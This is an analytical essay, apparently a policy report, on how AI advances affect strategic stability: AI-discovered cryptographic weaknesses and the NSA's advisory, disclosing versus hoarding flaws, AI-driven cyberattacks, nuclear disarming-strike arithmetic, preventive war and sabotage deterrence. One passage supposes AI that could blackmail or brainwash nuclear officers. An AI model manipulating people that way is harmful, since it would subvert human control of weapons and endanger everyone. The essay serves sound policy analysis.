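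On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, explains that one paper describes a new quantum attack on the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards, and the results in the other three support the security of lattice methods. A panel of outside cryptographers estimated that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations even against the weakest versions of the standards; the observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. According to Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?*, Anthropic acknowledged that the method beats existing ones only for keys much larger than anyone uses. Computers had checked the formal proofs, but human mathematicians had not yet checked them independently.

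Two days later the NSA announced that AI companies had privately disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". It called these discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat" and urged the operators of military and intelligence networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods. On the same day, the NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

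A US official told the Wall Street Journal that these discoveries are separate from Anthropic's published attack, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the same in an AP report carried by WSVN, a Florida television station. *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report in which Whitehouse called the discovery new and sound. He said it affected algorithms in use today, but he saw no immediate danger. The newspaper's sources attributed the findings to OpenAI and Anthropic, and two of those sources said the common 2,048-bit version of RSA remained unbroken.

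Officials have not named the weakened systems, but the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda tried to identify them from the NSA's guidance to operators. His *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) points out that the agency told operators to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521, but accepted RSA as a stopgap. He concludes that 256-bit curves, including P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. The evidence is indirect, and Matishak and Martin note that the NSA had not approved any of the listed methods for national security systems in the first place.

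Valsorda also suggested that both official statements could be true if the attack works but costs so much that few organisations can afford it. The browser maker Mozilla, which also had no inside information, is planning for a similar case. Its *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* assumes that well-resourced states may now be able to break at least one widely used system, and describes this as an "immediate but narrow threat" to high-value targets.

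Google announced on 4 December that its Chrome browser would start showing a full-page warning for websites with P-256 certificates in mid-March. CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* reports that slightly more than half of the certificates issued the month before contained a P-256 key. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi told Reuters that nothing in the browser makers' moves indicated a practical break of P-256.

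Academics may be approaching the same weakness in public. Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* describes a preprint from late October in which researchers in Bochum claim a faster general method for attacking elliptic curves. The preprint builds on other recent AI results that mathematicians are still checking, does not estimate how much computation an attack on P-256 would take, and has not been peer reviewed. Nobody has publicly recovered a private key with the method.

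The NSA has also been testing cryptographic standards with AI for months and keeping the results secret, according to a New York Times report cited by Cornelißen. Before its public warning, the agency reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the NSA. The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption* cites a report by the technology news outlet The Information that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had apparently already told staff to stop using the company's models to attack encryption because a major breakthrough could "melt the internet".

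There are good safety reasons for such a pause, but it would also leave the NSA knowing more than foreign governments, other companies or the public about which codes AI can break. That knowledge might not stay in the United States. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* warns that thieves could steal any codebreaking method that the companies hold.

### Telling the maker or keeping the flaw

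Armies and intelligence agencies use much of the same commercial software as everyone else, so a flaw that Mythos finds in an American network may also exist in a Chinese or Russian one. If an agency reports the flaw to the software's maker, the maker can fix it for everyone, including the agency's targets. Keeping the flaw secret lets the agency use it against those targets, but leaves hospitals, banks and armed forces at home exposed to anyone else who finds it.

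The United States decides whether to disclose a security flaw or keep it secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose current charter the White House published in 2017. An agency that learns of a new flaw submits it to a board of ten departments and agencies, including Commerce and Homeland Security as well as Defense and the CIA. The board considers how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do with it, and how valuable it is for intelligence. The charter favours disclosure but also allows compromises, such as circulating protective advice without describing the flaw. The NSA's December guidance resembled such a compromise, though no official has said whether the board discussed it.

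AI could find more flaws than this process can handle. In the 2023 financial year, the government used it to disclose 39 flaws to makers or the public. The Next Web reports that Mythos found thousands of zero-days in early tests, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. SecurityWeek reports that the model later found 23,000 potential vulnerabilities in 1,000 open-source projects. Many of these may be harmless or duplicates, but a board that discusses flaws individually could not keep up with even a small share of them. Makers would struggle too, because volunteers maintain many open-source projects.

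Rediscovery is another strain. If outsiders find a fraction q of the remaining hidden flaws each year, a fraction (1 − q)^t stays secret after t years. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, studied more than 200 zero-day exploits and put the yearly rate at about 5.7 per cent. The higher rates below are assumptions about a world in which many people use AI to search for flaws.

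| Share that outsiders find each year | Still secret after one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (Ablon and Bogart) | 94% | 84% | 75% |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 3% |

At a rediscovery rate of 50 per cent a year, a hoarded flaw quickly loses its value as a secret and becomes a danger at home. An agency with a good model has another reason to disclose flaws, because it could easily find replacements. But if the agency's AI is far ahead, rivals with weaker models might not rediscover its flaws for years, so a larger secret lead makes hoarding more tempting. Since the agency can't be sure how good its rivals' models are, it could easily misjudge how long a flaw will stay secret.

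Weaknesses in encryption are harder to handle, because there is often no single maker who can release a fix. Thousands of organisations have to replace their keys and software, and publishing the attack before they finish would help attackers. But if an agency keeps the attack secret, outsiders can't tell whether it is protecting users or exploiting them. They have reason to wonder about the NSA, which put a backdoor (a hidden means of access) into a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, as Cook (2026) recalls in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*.

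In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (2026), the software developer Andy Wang argues that the NSA may have known for years how to attack 256-bit elliptic curves. In 2015 the agency dropped P-256, one such curve, from its list of approved methods but restored RSA, an older method missing from the previous list, at about the same nominal strength. The NSA cited the prospect of quantum computers and the long life of older equipment. Wang finds this unconvincing, since a quantum computer would break RSA as well, but he has no direct evidence for his theory. If he is right, AI has now forced the agency to give up an intelligence source it had exploited for a decade.

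### Using a secret without losing it

A government that acts on all the messages it decodes may soon be unable to read new ones, because its target can realize that the code is broken and replace it. In May 1927 the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, read decoded Soviet telegrams aloud in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The Soviet government switched to one-time pads, which are unbreakable if used correctly, and the British lost their source.

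Britain was much more careful in the Second World War. Ultra was its name for intelligence from high-level enemy ciphers, especially those of the German Enigma machines. Few commanders received it, and they could not normally act on it unless the enemy could attribute their knowledge to another source. Before attacking supply ships bound for North Africa, the British would send a reconnaissance aircraft close enough for the crews to see it. German naval investigators examined Enigma's security several times and blamed their losses on spies or radar. In February 1942 the German navy nevertheless added a fourth rotor to the machines its Atlantic submarines used, and the Allies could not read most of the submarines' messages until December.

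A state with secret AI codebreaking would face the same restriction. It might read millions of messages a day and still have to let many opportunities pass, because a run of unlikely successes would make its rivals suspicious. The rivals' AI might notice the pattern sooner than the German investigators did. The restriction weakens if the state is preparing a single surprise attack and no longer cares about losing the source afterwards.

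Defensive measures can reveal a secret. The NSA did not name the systems affected by the December discoveries, but it had to give its own operators guidance on what to replace. Valsorda published his inference about 256-bit curves the same day, and foreign intelligence services can read that guidance too.

### Will hacking become strategic?

States have so far used hacking mainly for espionage and limited sabotage. Michael Sulmeyer, a former senior US official for cyber policy, expects AI to change this. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026), a paper for RAND, he gives three reasons why hacking has rarely had broad and lasting effects: attackers could not reliably predict what their operations would do, complicated secrecy rules got in the way, and there were too few experts to carry out sophisticated attacks on a large scale. He considers the shortage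 of experts the most important limit and the one AI will ease most.

The test results support his view on the supply of skill. A model that can sometimes take over a simulated network without help can run in many copies, whereas an expert takes years to train. Finding the weakness in HAWK, which people had missed for two years, took days of computing. But AISI's simulations don't show how well the copies would do against active defenders, and the copies may all make the same mistakes.

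Predicting a cyberattack's effects looks harder to automate. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within about six hours by operating switches by hand, sooner than a determined enemy would want. NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack on Ukraine in 2017, spread far beyond its target and caused damage worldwide that the White House put at $10 billion. AI could help planners simulate a power grid, but only if they had good data on its equipment and on how its staff would respond. An attacker hoping to disable a whole country would need hundreds of such predictions to be right on the same day.

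Patching also limits what an attacker can do, though unevenly. Mozilla says it protected Firefox users within three hours of the disclosure of a security incident in November. In encryption, Martin reports that ML-KEM already protects about 70 per cent of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, and that Cloudflare has moved its deadline for a full switch from 2029 to 2027. But Sabin (2026) notes in *NSA urges immediate encryption upgrade after private AI warnings* that some devices have their encryption built in for their entire working life. Power stations and weapons tend to have long working lives, so they may stay vulnerable for decades, well after browsers are safe. Patching also cannot protect messages that a rival has already recorded.

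The risk from AI hacking depends heavily on how far the attacker's AI is ahead of the defender's. If both sides have similar models, defenders can search their own software for the same flaws, and they have the source code and the right to change it. They still have to install every fix, because an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. If one state secretly has a much better model, its rivals won't know which flaws to look for, and it could set up access to many networks before any of them reacts. AI makes large-scale espionage more likely than a lasting nationwide shutdown, because an attacker can check whether it is reading the right files but can't fully test a shutdown without revealing that it can cause one.

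## Whether an AI lead can defeat a nuclear-armed rival

A state with secret AI could spy on a nuclear-armed rival, or beat its army in a border war, and still lack a decisive advantage, because the rival could retaliate with nuclear weapons. People who think AI could overcome this obstacle have proposed five main ways: finding and destroying the rival's submarines and mobile launchers, disabling its nuclear command by cyberattack, shooting down nearly all its missiles, mass-producing autonomous weapons, and inventing a weapon nobody foresaw.

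### Why a weak state can deter a strong one

A state's second-strike force is the set of nuclear weapons it expects to survive an attack and could use in reply. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, say that such forces did much to keep the United States and the Soviet Union out of all-out war, because whichever side attacked first could expect the other to destroy it. States put these weapons where they are hard to hit, such as on submarines, on trucks and in hardened silos.

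In his chapter of the RAND volume *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon concludes that even an enormous AI-driven economic boom would not let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival. To do that, the state would need either a first strike that destroys the rival's weapons or a near-perfect defence against them. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy but is very dangerous to invade because it has nuclear weapons. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea but has not been able to make it give up its weapons.

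In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a state that controlled superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could probably destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival used them. He thinks superintelligence would do the work of a billion brilliant scientists and leave older armed forces "hopelessly outclassed" within a few years.

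### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose that an attacker has to destroy N weapons and has a chance p of destroying each one. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all is:

p^N

| Chance of destroying each weapon (p) | Chance of destroying all of 10 submarines | Chance of destroying all of 100 launchers | Average number of launchers left out of 100 |
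|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% | 5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 1 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 100 launchers, the attacker needs about a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each one. For each launcher, the attacker has to find it, keep track of it, deliver a weapon that works and hit close enough. If each of these four steps succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the chance of destroying a given launcher is only about 96 per cent.

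N is the number of separate targets, not the number of warheads. Britain normally has only one missile submarine on patrol, so an attacker would have to find that boat and strike the others in port, which would be much easier than disarming Russia or China. But a decisive advantage has to hold against every rival. Even with a 90 per cent chance of disarming each of three rivals, the chance of disarming all three is only 73 per cent if the outcomes are independent.

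A leader might accept a few surviving weapons, which would lower the required p. The size of the reduction depends on which weapons survive, because one launcher may carry a single warhead while an American missile submarine typically carries about 90.

### Submarines and mobile launchers

To find a submarine, AI would have to pick out a faint signal from the noise of the sea, usually by combining readings from many sensors. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made as much progress as it would have made in a century at the old pace. The last of the US Navy's planned Columbia-class submarines would then enter service facing detection technology fifty years ahead of what its designers expected it to face at the end of its working life.

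This is a thought experiment, but Pruet and colleagues link it to real research. Superconductors can sense the small magnetic disturbance from a submarine's hull, but they need extreme cold. Researchers are using generative AI to look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make the sensors easier to use at sea. Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that nobody had confirmed a breakthrough.

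Even a breakthrough in submarine detection would leave much physical work. Magnetic detectors now pick up a submarine only within about a kilometre, so covering the world's 361 million square kilometres of ocean would take about 115 million fixed sensors. Extending the range to 10 km would cut the number to a little over one million, because the area each sensor covers grows with the square of its range. An attacker would still have to build and power the sensors, and connect them through seawater, which blocks most radio signals. It could use far fewer by watching the likely patrol areas, or by following submarines from the few ports they use.

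The target also keeps moving after the attacker finds it. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. In that time, a submarine travelling at 5 knots covers 4.6 km, and a launcher driving at 40 km/h covers 20 km. The attacker has to track the target until the weapon lands, or strike from much closer. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew more than a thousand strikes against Iraq's Scud missile forces, but a US Air Force survey later found no firm proof that they had destroyed a single mobile launcher. Some of the launchers that aircrews reported hitting may have been decoys or ordinary trucks. Both sensors and decoys have improved enormously since then.

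Fearon expects defenders to make the search harder by adding decoys, keeping some bombers in the air and hiding spare weapons. If submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into large lakes, out of reach of foreign navies. He also cites an argument by Edward Geist of RAND that combining the sensor data for a disarming strike may be impossible for any computer, because the number of possible interpretations grows too quickly. Geist's argument applies to guaranteed answers, but tracking software often gets useful approximate ones. An attacker therefore has reason to doubt a high estimate of p, but the argument doesn't show that every launcher is safe.

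*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a post by the blogger pimpale, adds that AI-assisted research might improve missile guidance. A more precise strike would kill fewer people, which could make it politically easier to order. Better guidance helps only against targets the attacker has already found.

### Nuclear command

A cyberattack on a rival's command network could stop many weapons from firing without the attacker having to find any of them. AI would have to get into isolated parts of the network, stay hidden and shut everything down at the same moment. The only physical work may be getting an infected device inside. AI's results on hacking tests make this more plausible than it was a few years ago, but public tests have not covered networks of this kind.

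A shared network breaks the assumption that each weapon is a separate problem. If the attacker has a chance c of disabling the whole network, and otherwise has to destroy the weapons one by one, its total chance of success is:

c + (1 − c)p^N

If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, its chance of destroying them all is 0.6 per cent. Adding a cyberattack that has an even chance of disabling all the launchers raises the chance of success to just over 50 per cent. Almost all of that comes from the cyberattack, so the attacker gains little by improving its missiles, and the defender gains little by adding launchers to the same network.

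In October 2010 a hardware fault at one launch control centre in Wyoming cut the US Air Force's normal contact with 50 nuclear missiles for almost an hour. The Air Force said it could still have launched them from an aircraft. The fault shows how one failure can affect many weapons and why states keep separate ways to send orders.

Fearon points out that disabling command would only work for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender restored contact. Defenders can isolate their networks more strictly and use printed tables of random codes. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic launch system, the "dead hand". Rendall and colleagues think such a system might appeal to weaker states that are losing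 ground. These measures make an attack on command less useful, but an automatic system can launch by mistake.

The officers who run a state's nuclear command are another shared weakness. Fearon admits he doesn't know what a state could do if AI learned to blackmail or brainwash them. He thinks a state facing AI with that much power over people would have worse problems than the safety of its missiles.

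The attacker has shared weaknesses too. Suppose its sensors have a 95 per cent chance of working against every launcher and a 5 per cent chance of failing against all of them, perhaps because of one clever decoy. The average p is still 0.95, but the chance of complete success is now 95 per cent instead of 0.6 per cent. But if the sensors fail, all 100 launchers survive. A leader considering a strike would need to know which of these situations it was in, and a successful test against one launcher could not show this.

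### Missile defence

A defence system has only minutes to tell warheads from decoys and guide interceptors to the warheads. AI could help with both tasks, but someone still has to build the interceptors, radars and satellites. The main US defence against intercontinental missiles has 44 interceptors after more than two decades of work, and it has hit its target in little more than half of its tests. Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner, who expects that robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile.

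A partial defence would be more useful to an attacker than to a state waiting for an attack, because it would face only the weapons that survived the first strike. Suppose the attacker destroys each of 100 single-warhead launchers with a chance of 0.95 and can intercept each surviving missile with a chance q, also 0.95. The chance that no warhead gets through is:

[1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)]^N = 0.9975^100 ≈ 78%

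Either system alone would have succeeded only 0.6 per cent of the time. Combining them gives the best numerical argument for a decisive advantage, because neither has to be close to perfect. But the result depends heavily on the number of warheads. If one American-sized submarine survives and fires 90 warheads, the same defence has only about a 1 per cent chance of stopping them all, and decoys would lower that chance further.

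A defender can also avoid the interceptors. Fearon lists missiles that change course unpredictably, weapons that travel part of the way round the Earth in orbit, and underwater drones released near ports. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because of American missile defence. Fearon also suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the attacker's country and hide them there. Hidden bombs would create a permanent danger of accident or theft. Some of these countermeasures would also take years to prepare, so a state that first learned of the defence on the day of the attack could use only what it already had.

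### Mass-produced autonomous weapons

Aschenbrenner also expects robot factories to multiply until their owner can overwhelm any opponent with "billions of drones". He imagines mouse-sized drones slipping behind enemy lines to find and sabotage nuclear forces. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a similar industrial explosion, in which robots build the factories that make more robots. They calculate that one insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar, so a state might be able to build such an arsenal quickly and in secret.

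How soon this could matter depends on how fast the factories multiply. In one of their rough examples, based on today's construction times, the stock of automated factories doubles about every two and a half years, so a thousandfold increase takes about 25 years. They also give reasons to think robots could earn back their cost in six months. If production doubled every six months, the same increase would take five years. Even five years is far longer than the lead of a few months that Aschenbrenner thinks might be decisive.

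Small drones can destroy some nuclear forces much more easily than others. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia on lorries and damaged or destroyed several of its long-range bombers on open airfields. The same drones could not have reached a submerged submarine or broken through a missile silo door, which can weigh about 100 tonnes. Defenders can shelter bombers and move them more often, although shelters cost far more than the drones.

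Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, discuss the view that AI can't quickly give a state military dominance because military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons. They note that robotics has advanced comparatively slowly, which could delay the factories needed to build those weapons. Armed forces must also learn to use the new weapons. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it.

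A large army of machines could still transform a war against a state without nuclear weapons. Fearon notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He suspects that better surveillance and targeting will generally favour defenders once both sides have them, because attackers have to cross open ground. He expects limited gains against a nuclear power, such as a piece of disputed territory, because the losing side could threaten to use nuclear weapons before the machines reached its capital.

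### A weapon nobody foresaw

In March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND warned a US Senate committee that AGI might lead to "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon" (The Washington Times, 2025). His example was a hacking capability that would let its owner strike first and leave the enemy unable to hack back. That would be a serious military advantage, but the enemy could still retaliate with nuclear missiles unless the attack disabled them too. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers the broader possibility of a weapon that gets past cyber defences, disables enemy command and outperforms any opposing system.

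This worry has some historical precedent. Chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States used an atomic bomb less than seven years later. Pruet and colleagues observe that other important advances, such as quantum codebreaking algorithms and gene editing, also came as surprises, although they consider it an open question whether AI can make discoveries of that kind. A new hacking method might not need the huge factories that the bomb did, so it could become usable much faster.

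A new weapon would still have to stop nuclear retaliation. An engineered disease could kill much of a country's population without preventing submarines already at sea from firing. Making every missile's electronics fail would prevent retaliation, but nobody has described how AI could do this to shielded equipment hidden in different places. The weapon would have to affect the nuclear forces, their communications or the people who control them, so it would face some of the same obstacles as the other four routes.

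Fearon objects that if people can credit AI with any ability they imagine, they can invent an answer to every defence, and sensible discussion of policy becomes impossible. He suggests some limits, starting with the fact that AI can't break the laws of physics. It also can't predict a coin toss it has no way to observe. It therefore couldn't predict the course of a submarine whose captain chose it at random, though it might still detect the submarine. Nor can AI reliably forecast events that depend on vast numbers of unknown details. These limits rule out some wonder weapons, but they don't rule out discoveries that nobody has yet considered.

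### What the two sides disagree about

Aschenbrenner and his critics disagree partly about the speed of AI progress. He thinks that if AI improves itself very quickly, a lead of a few months could be the difference between systems of roughly human ability and much stronger ones. Short leads would also be more valuable if AI compressed a century of progress into a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that even very advanced AI may not give a decisive advantage over a rival whose AI is only slightly worse. For example, a state at the thirtieth level of ability might dominate one at the fifteenth but not one at the twenty-ninth. They add that rivals can narrow the gap by stealing models or sabotaging the leader's data centres.

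Another disagreement is about how long it takes to turn an invention into a working weapon. Aschenbrenner accepts that unknown limits and frictions could slow this down, but he expects rapidly multiplying robot factories to overcome the main shortage. Fearon thinks the hardest part may be organising people and industry. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm requires factories, training and thousands of small decisions, often made by people with conflicting interests.

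They also differ over how easily rivals can respond. Suppose that the leader needs B years to turn a discovery into a working force, its rival takes D years to notice, and the rival then needs C years to put a countermeasure in place. The leader gets a period in which it could strike only if:

B < D + C

If an undersea sensor network takes four years to build, and the rival notices after two and needs three more to adapt, the leader has one year to use the network before the rival adapts. If the rival can adapt in one year by moving its submarines to safer waters, it will have done so before the network is finished. AI could shorten the leader's building time, but the rival's own AI could shorten its adaptation time. Adaptation time also varies greatly by countermeasure. A state can send bombers into the air within minutes, but a new class of submarines takes more than a decade.

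Fearon gives good reasons to think that a large nuclear power could find a countermeasure to most of the proposed attacks, but he is less convincing about whether it would do so in time. He accepts that AI could improve the odds of a first strike against unchanged forces, and expects the threatened state to respond, but a secret programme could delay that response. Aschenbrenner does not estimate the number of sensors, the time needed to install them, or p. The published arguments do not establish a decisive advantage over Russia or China, but a state with only one submarine at sea has much less margin for error.

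States could reduce the danger before anyone knows whether an AI lead can defeat a nuclear-armed rival. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons rather than concentrate on winning the race to advanced AI. Separate communication systems and better-hidden launchers would protect a country even if it misjudged a rival's AI.

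### How secrecy helps and hinders the attacker

An attacker benefits from surprise because states do not keep all their nuclear forces on full alert. Suppose a country has 90 launchers in known garages and ten on the road. If the attacker has a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each launcher in a garage and an 80 per cent chance of destroying each one on the road, it has about a 10 per cent chance of destroying all 100. If the country receives a warning and sends every launcher out, the chance falls to about one in five billion. Even with surprise, the strike in this example would probably fail to destroy every launcher.

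Secrecy also makes it harder for the attacker to learn whether its weapons work. To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon works at least 99.9 per cent of the time, it would need about 3,000 independent, realistic tests without a failure. It might run millions of simulations, but these could all share the same mistake about a rival's decoys or equipment. Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate such a complicated operation's chance of success, because nobody can rehearse it in full against the real enemy.

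The effect of secrecy also differs between the routes. A state can search for a flaw in a command network, or for a new scientific principle, inside a data centre where outsiders can see almost nothing. Spreading a million sensors across the oceans or regularly launching interceptors gives rivals more chances to notice, which shortens D. A state that waits to build the equipment until it is ready to attack avoids early discovery but has less time to find faults in it.

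Some parts of a disarming strike, especially tracking, can be practised in secret. In 1978 the submarine USS Batfish followed a Soviet missile submarine in the Atlantic for about six weeks, apparently undetected. The Soviet navy learned how exposed its submarines were partly from John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist whose spy ring operated until 1985. It built quieter submarines and, as its missiles gained range, kept many of its submarines close to home, where its fleet could protect them.

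## How rivals respond to a programme they cannot see

A state that only suspects a rival of having a secret AI programme has very little information for deciding whether to wait, spy, sabotage or fight. If it guesses wrong, it may attack a programme that does not exist. The Soviet navy, by contrast, had a spy to tell it what the Americans could do.

### Why suspicion can lead to war

James Fearon explained the underlying problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys lives and wealth, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. A commitment problem can stop them. A state that is about to become much stronger can promise not to use its new strength against the other, and may mean it, but nobody can make it keep the promise later. The other state may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a chance. Fearon doubts, however,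 that AI could disarm a large nuclear power.

Secrecy adds doubt about whether the first state is getting stronger at all. Suppose that a rival expects to get 0.3 of what is at stake if it fights now. If it waits, it expects 0.5 if the suspected programme doesn't exist and 0.2 if it does. These numbers are assumptions, chosen to show how the argument works. If the rival believes with probability b that the programme exists, waiting is worth:

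0.5(1 − b) + 0.2b = 0.5 − 0.3b

This drops below 0.3 once b is more than two-thirds. The rival then prefers war, whether or not there is a programme. More generally, let F be the value of fighting now, N the value of waiting if there is no programme, and P the value of waiting if there is one. As long as F is larger than P, the rival prefers war when:

b > (N − F) / (N − P)

| Fighting now (F) | Waiting, no programme (N) | Waiting, programme exists (P) | Rival prefers war when b is above |
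|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 67% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Never |

A rival that expects to lose everything if the programme succeeds will fight on weaker evidence that the programme exists. If the state running the programme has nuclear weapons, the rival needs stronger evidence, because fighting a nuclear-armed state is worth very little. In the last row, even a rival that is certain the programme exists would rather wait than fight.

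Secrecy can raise b. Suppose the rival starts out 50 per cent confident that the state has a secret programme, then sees it building a heavily guarded data centre. The rival thinks a state with a secret programme would build such a centre 90 per cent of the time, and a state without one would build it 30 per cent of the time, for ordinary classified work. The rival's belief rises to 75 per cent, which is enough for war in the first row of the table.

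The rival might then send spies, who find nothing. If tight secrecy means they would discover a real programme only 20 per cent of the time, the rival's belief that one exists falls only from 75 to 71 per cent. If they would discover it 90 per cent of the time, the belief falls to 23 per cent. An innocent state that hides all its military work therefore has no good way to prove its innocence.

The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because it believed Iraq was hiding chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. American investigators later found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Saddam Hussein had allowed some doubt to persist because he wanted Iran to fear him. But Iraq could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the invasion is weak evidence of how the United States and China would treat each other.

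Rivals can also suspect a government because of what its companies do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research finding that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, as an extension of American state power, even though a private company, Google DeepMind, had built it. If they view today's models the same way, a commercial release could alarm Beijing even if Washington had no secret programme.

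Experts disagree about how likely a preventive war over AI is. Patell and Guest put the estimates of Dan Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of the range and those of Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the low end. One precedent supports the lower estimates. In 1963 the Kennedy administration sounded out the Soviet Union about acting against China's nuclear programme, but neither country attacked, and China tested its first bomb the following year.

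War may be more likely if a crisis has already begun for other reasons. Rendall and colleagues argue that even an unjustified fear of a disarming strike could make states quick to attack. Secret hacking adds to the danger because a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its opponent had already got into its systems, and both sides could then expect to win.

### Spying, racing and sabotage

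Espionage can calm a rival as well as help it catch up. In 1960 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961 US intelligence had satellite photographs and estimated that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers. But photographs of data centres can't show what the chips are running. Hacking into a data centre could, but spying on a network takes much the same tools as sabotaging it, so a state that discovers an intruder may assume that the intruder is planning sabotage.

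A state can also respond by racing to build up its own AI. The United States started its atomic bomb project largely because it feared that Germany would get the bomb first. In late 1944 American investigators went through captured papers in Strasbourg and found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The project continued anyway, and only one of its scientists, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for that reason. Racing also makes a state look more dangerous to its rivals.

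A state may try to slow a rival through sabotage because it looks safer than war. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Its designers knew which controllers the plant used and how Iran had arranged the machines, but they gained only a limited delay because Iran replaced the centrifuges.

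Someone sabotaging an AI programme would need similar knowledge. If an attacker cuts the power to a training run, the developer loses only the work done since it last saved a copy of the model. The attacker could do more damage by destroying the chips or by corrupting the training without anyone noticing. Once the model is finished, its owner can keep copies in several places, so an attack on one data centre would reduce how many copies the owner could run but wouldn't eliminate the model.

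### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang propose keeping the peace through the threat of sabotage, an idea they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, describe it as a counterpart to the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Each state knows this in advance, so none has much reason to try.

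The threat works only if rivals notice the bid in time and know what to hit. Suppose a state thinks its rivals have a 30 per cent chance of finding its secret project and, if they find it, a 50 per cent chance of stopping it. It would then put its chance of losing the project at only 15 per cent, and might well go ahead. Nuclear deterrence doesn't have this weakness to the same degree. A country under nuclear attack knows it has been attacked, and it can retaliate against cities whose location everybody knows.

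The threat of sabotage gives states a reason to hide their projects better, for example by moving them underground or spreading them over several sites. Because there is no agreed definition of a bid for dominance, a rival might also mistake an ordinary commercial training run for one and sabotage it. This form of deterrence, known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is more plausible against today's leading companies, whose data centres are large and well known and whose security is weak, than against a classified programme.

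### What players did in RAND's exercises

RAND has tested how officials might behave in such a crisis in a series of role-playing exercises. One scenario, "Cyber Surprise", concerns a Chinese programme that the United States barely understands. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six sessions held in 2025. The players were RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior national security officials. They played members of the cabinet-level committee that advises the US president in emergencies.

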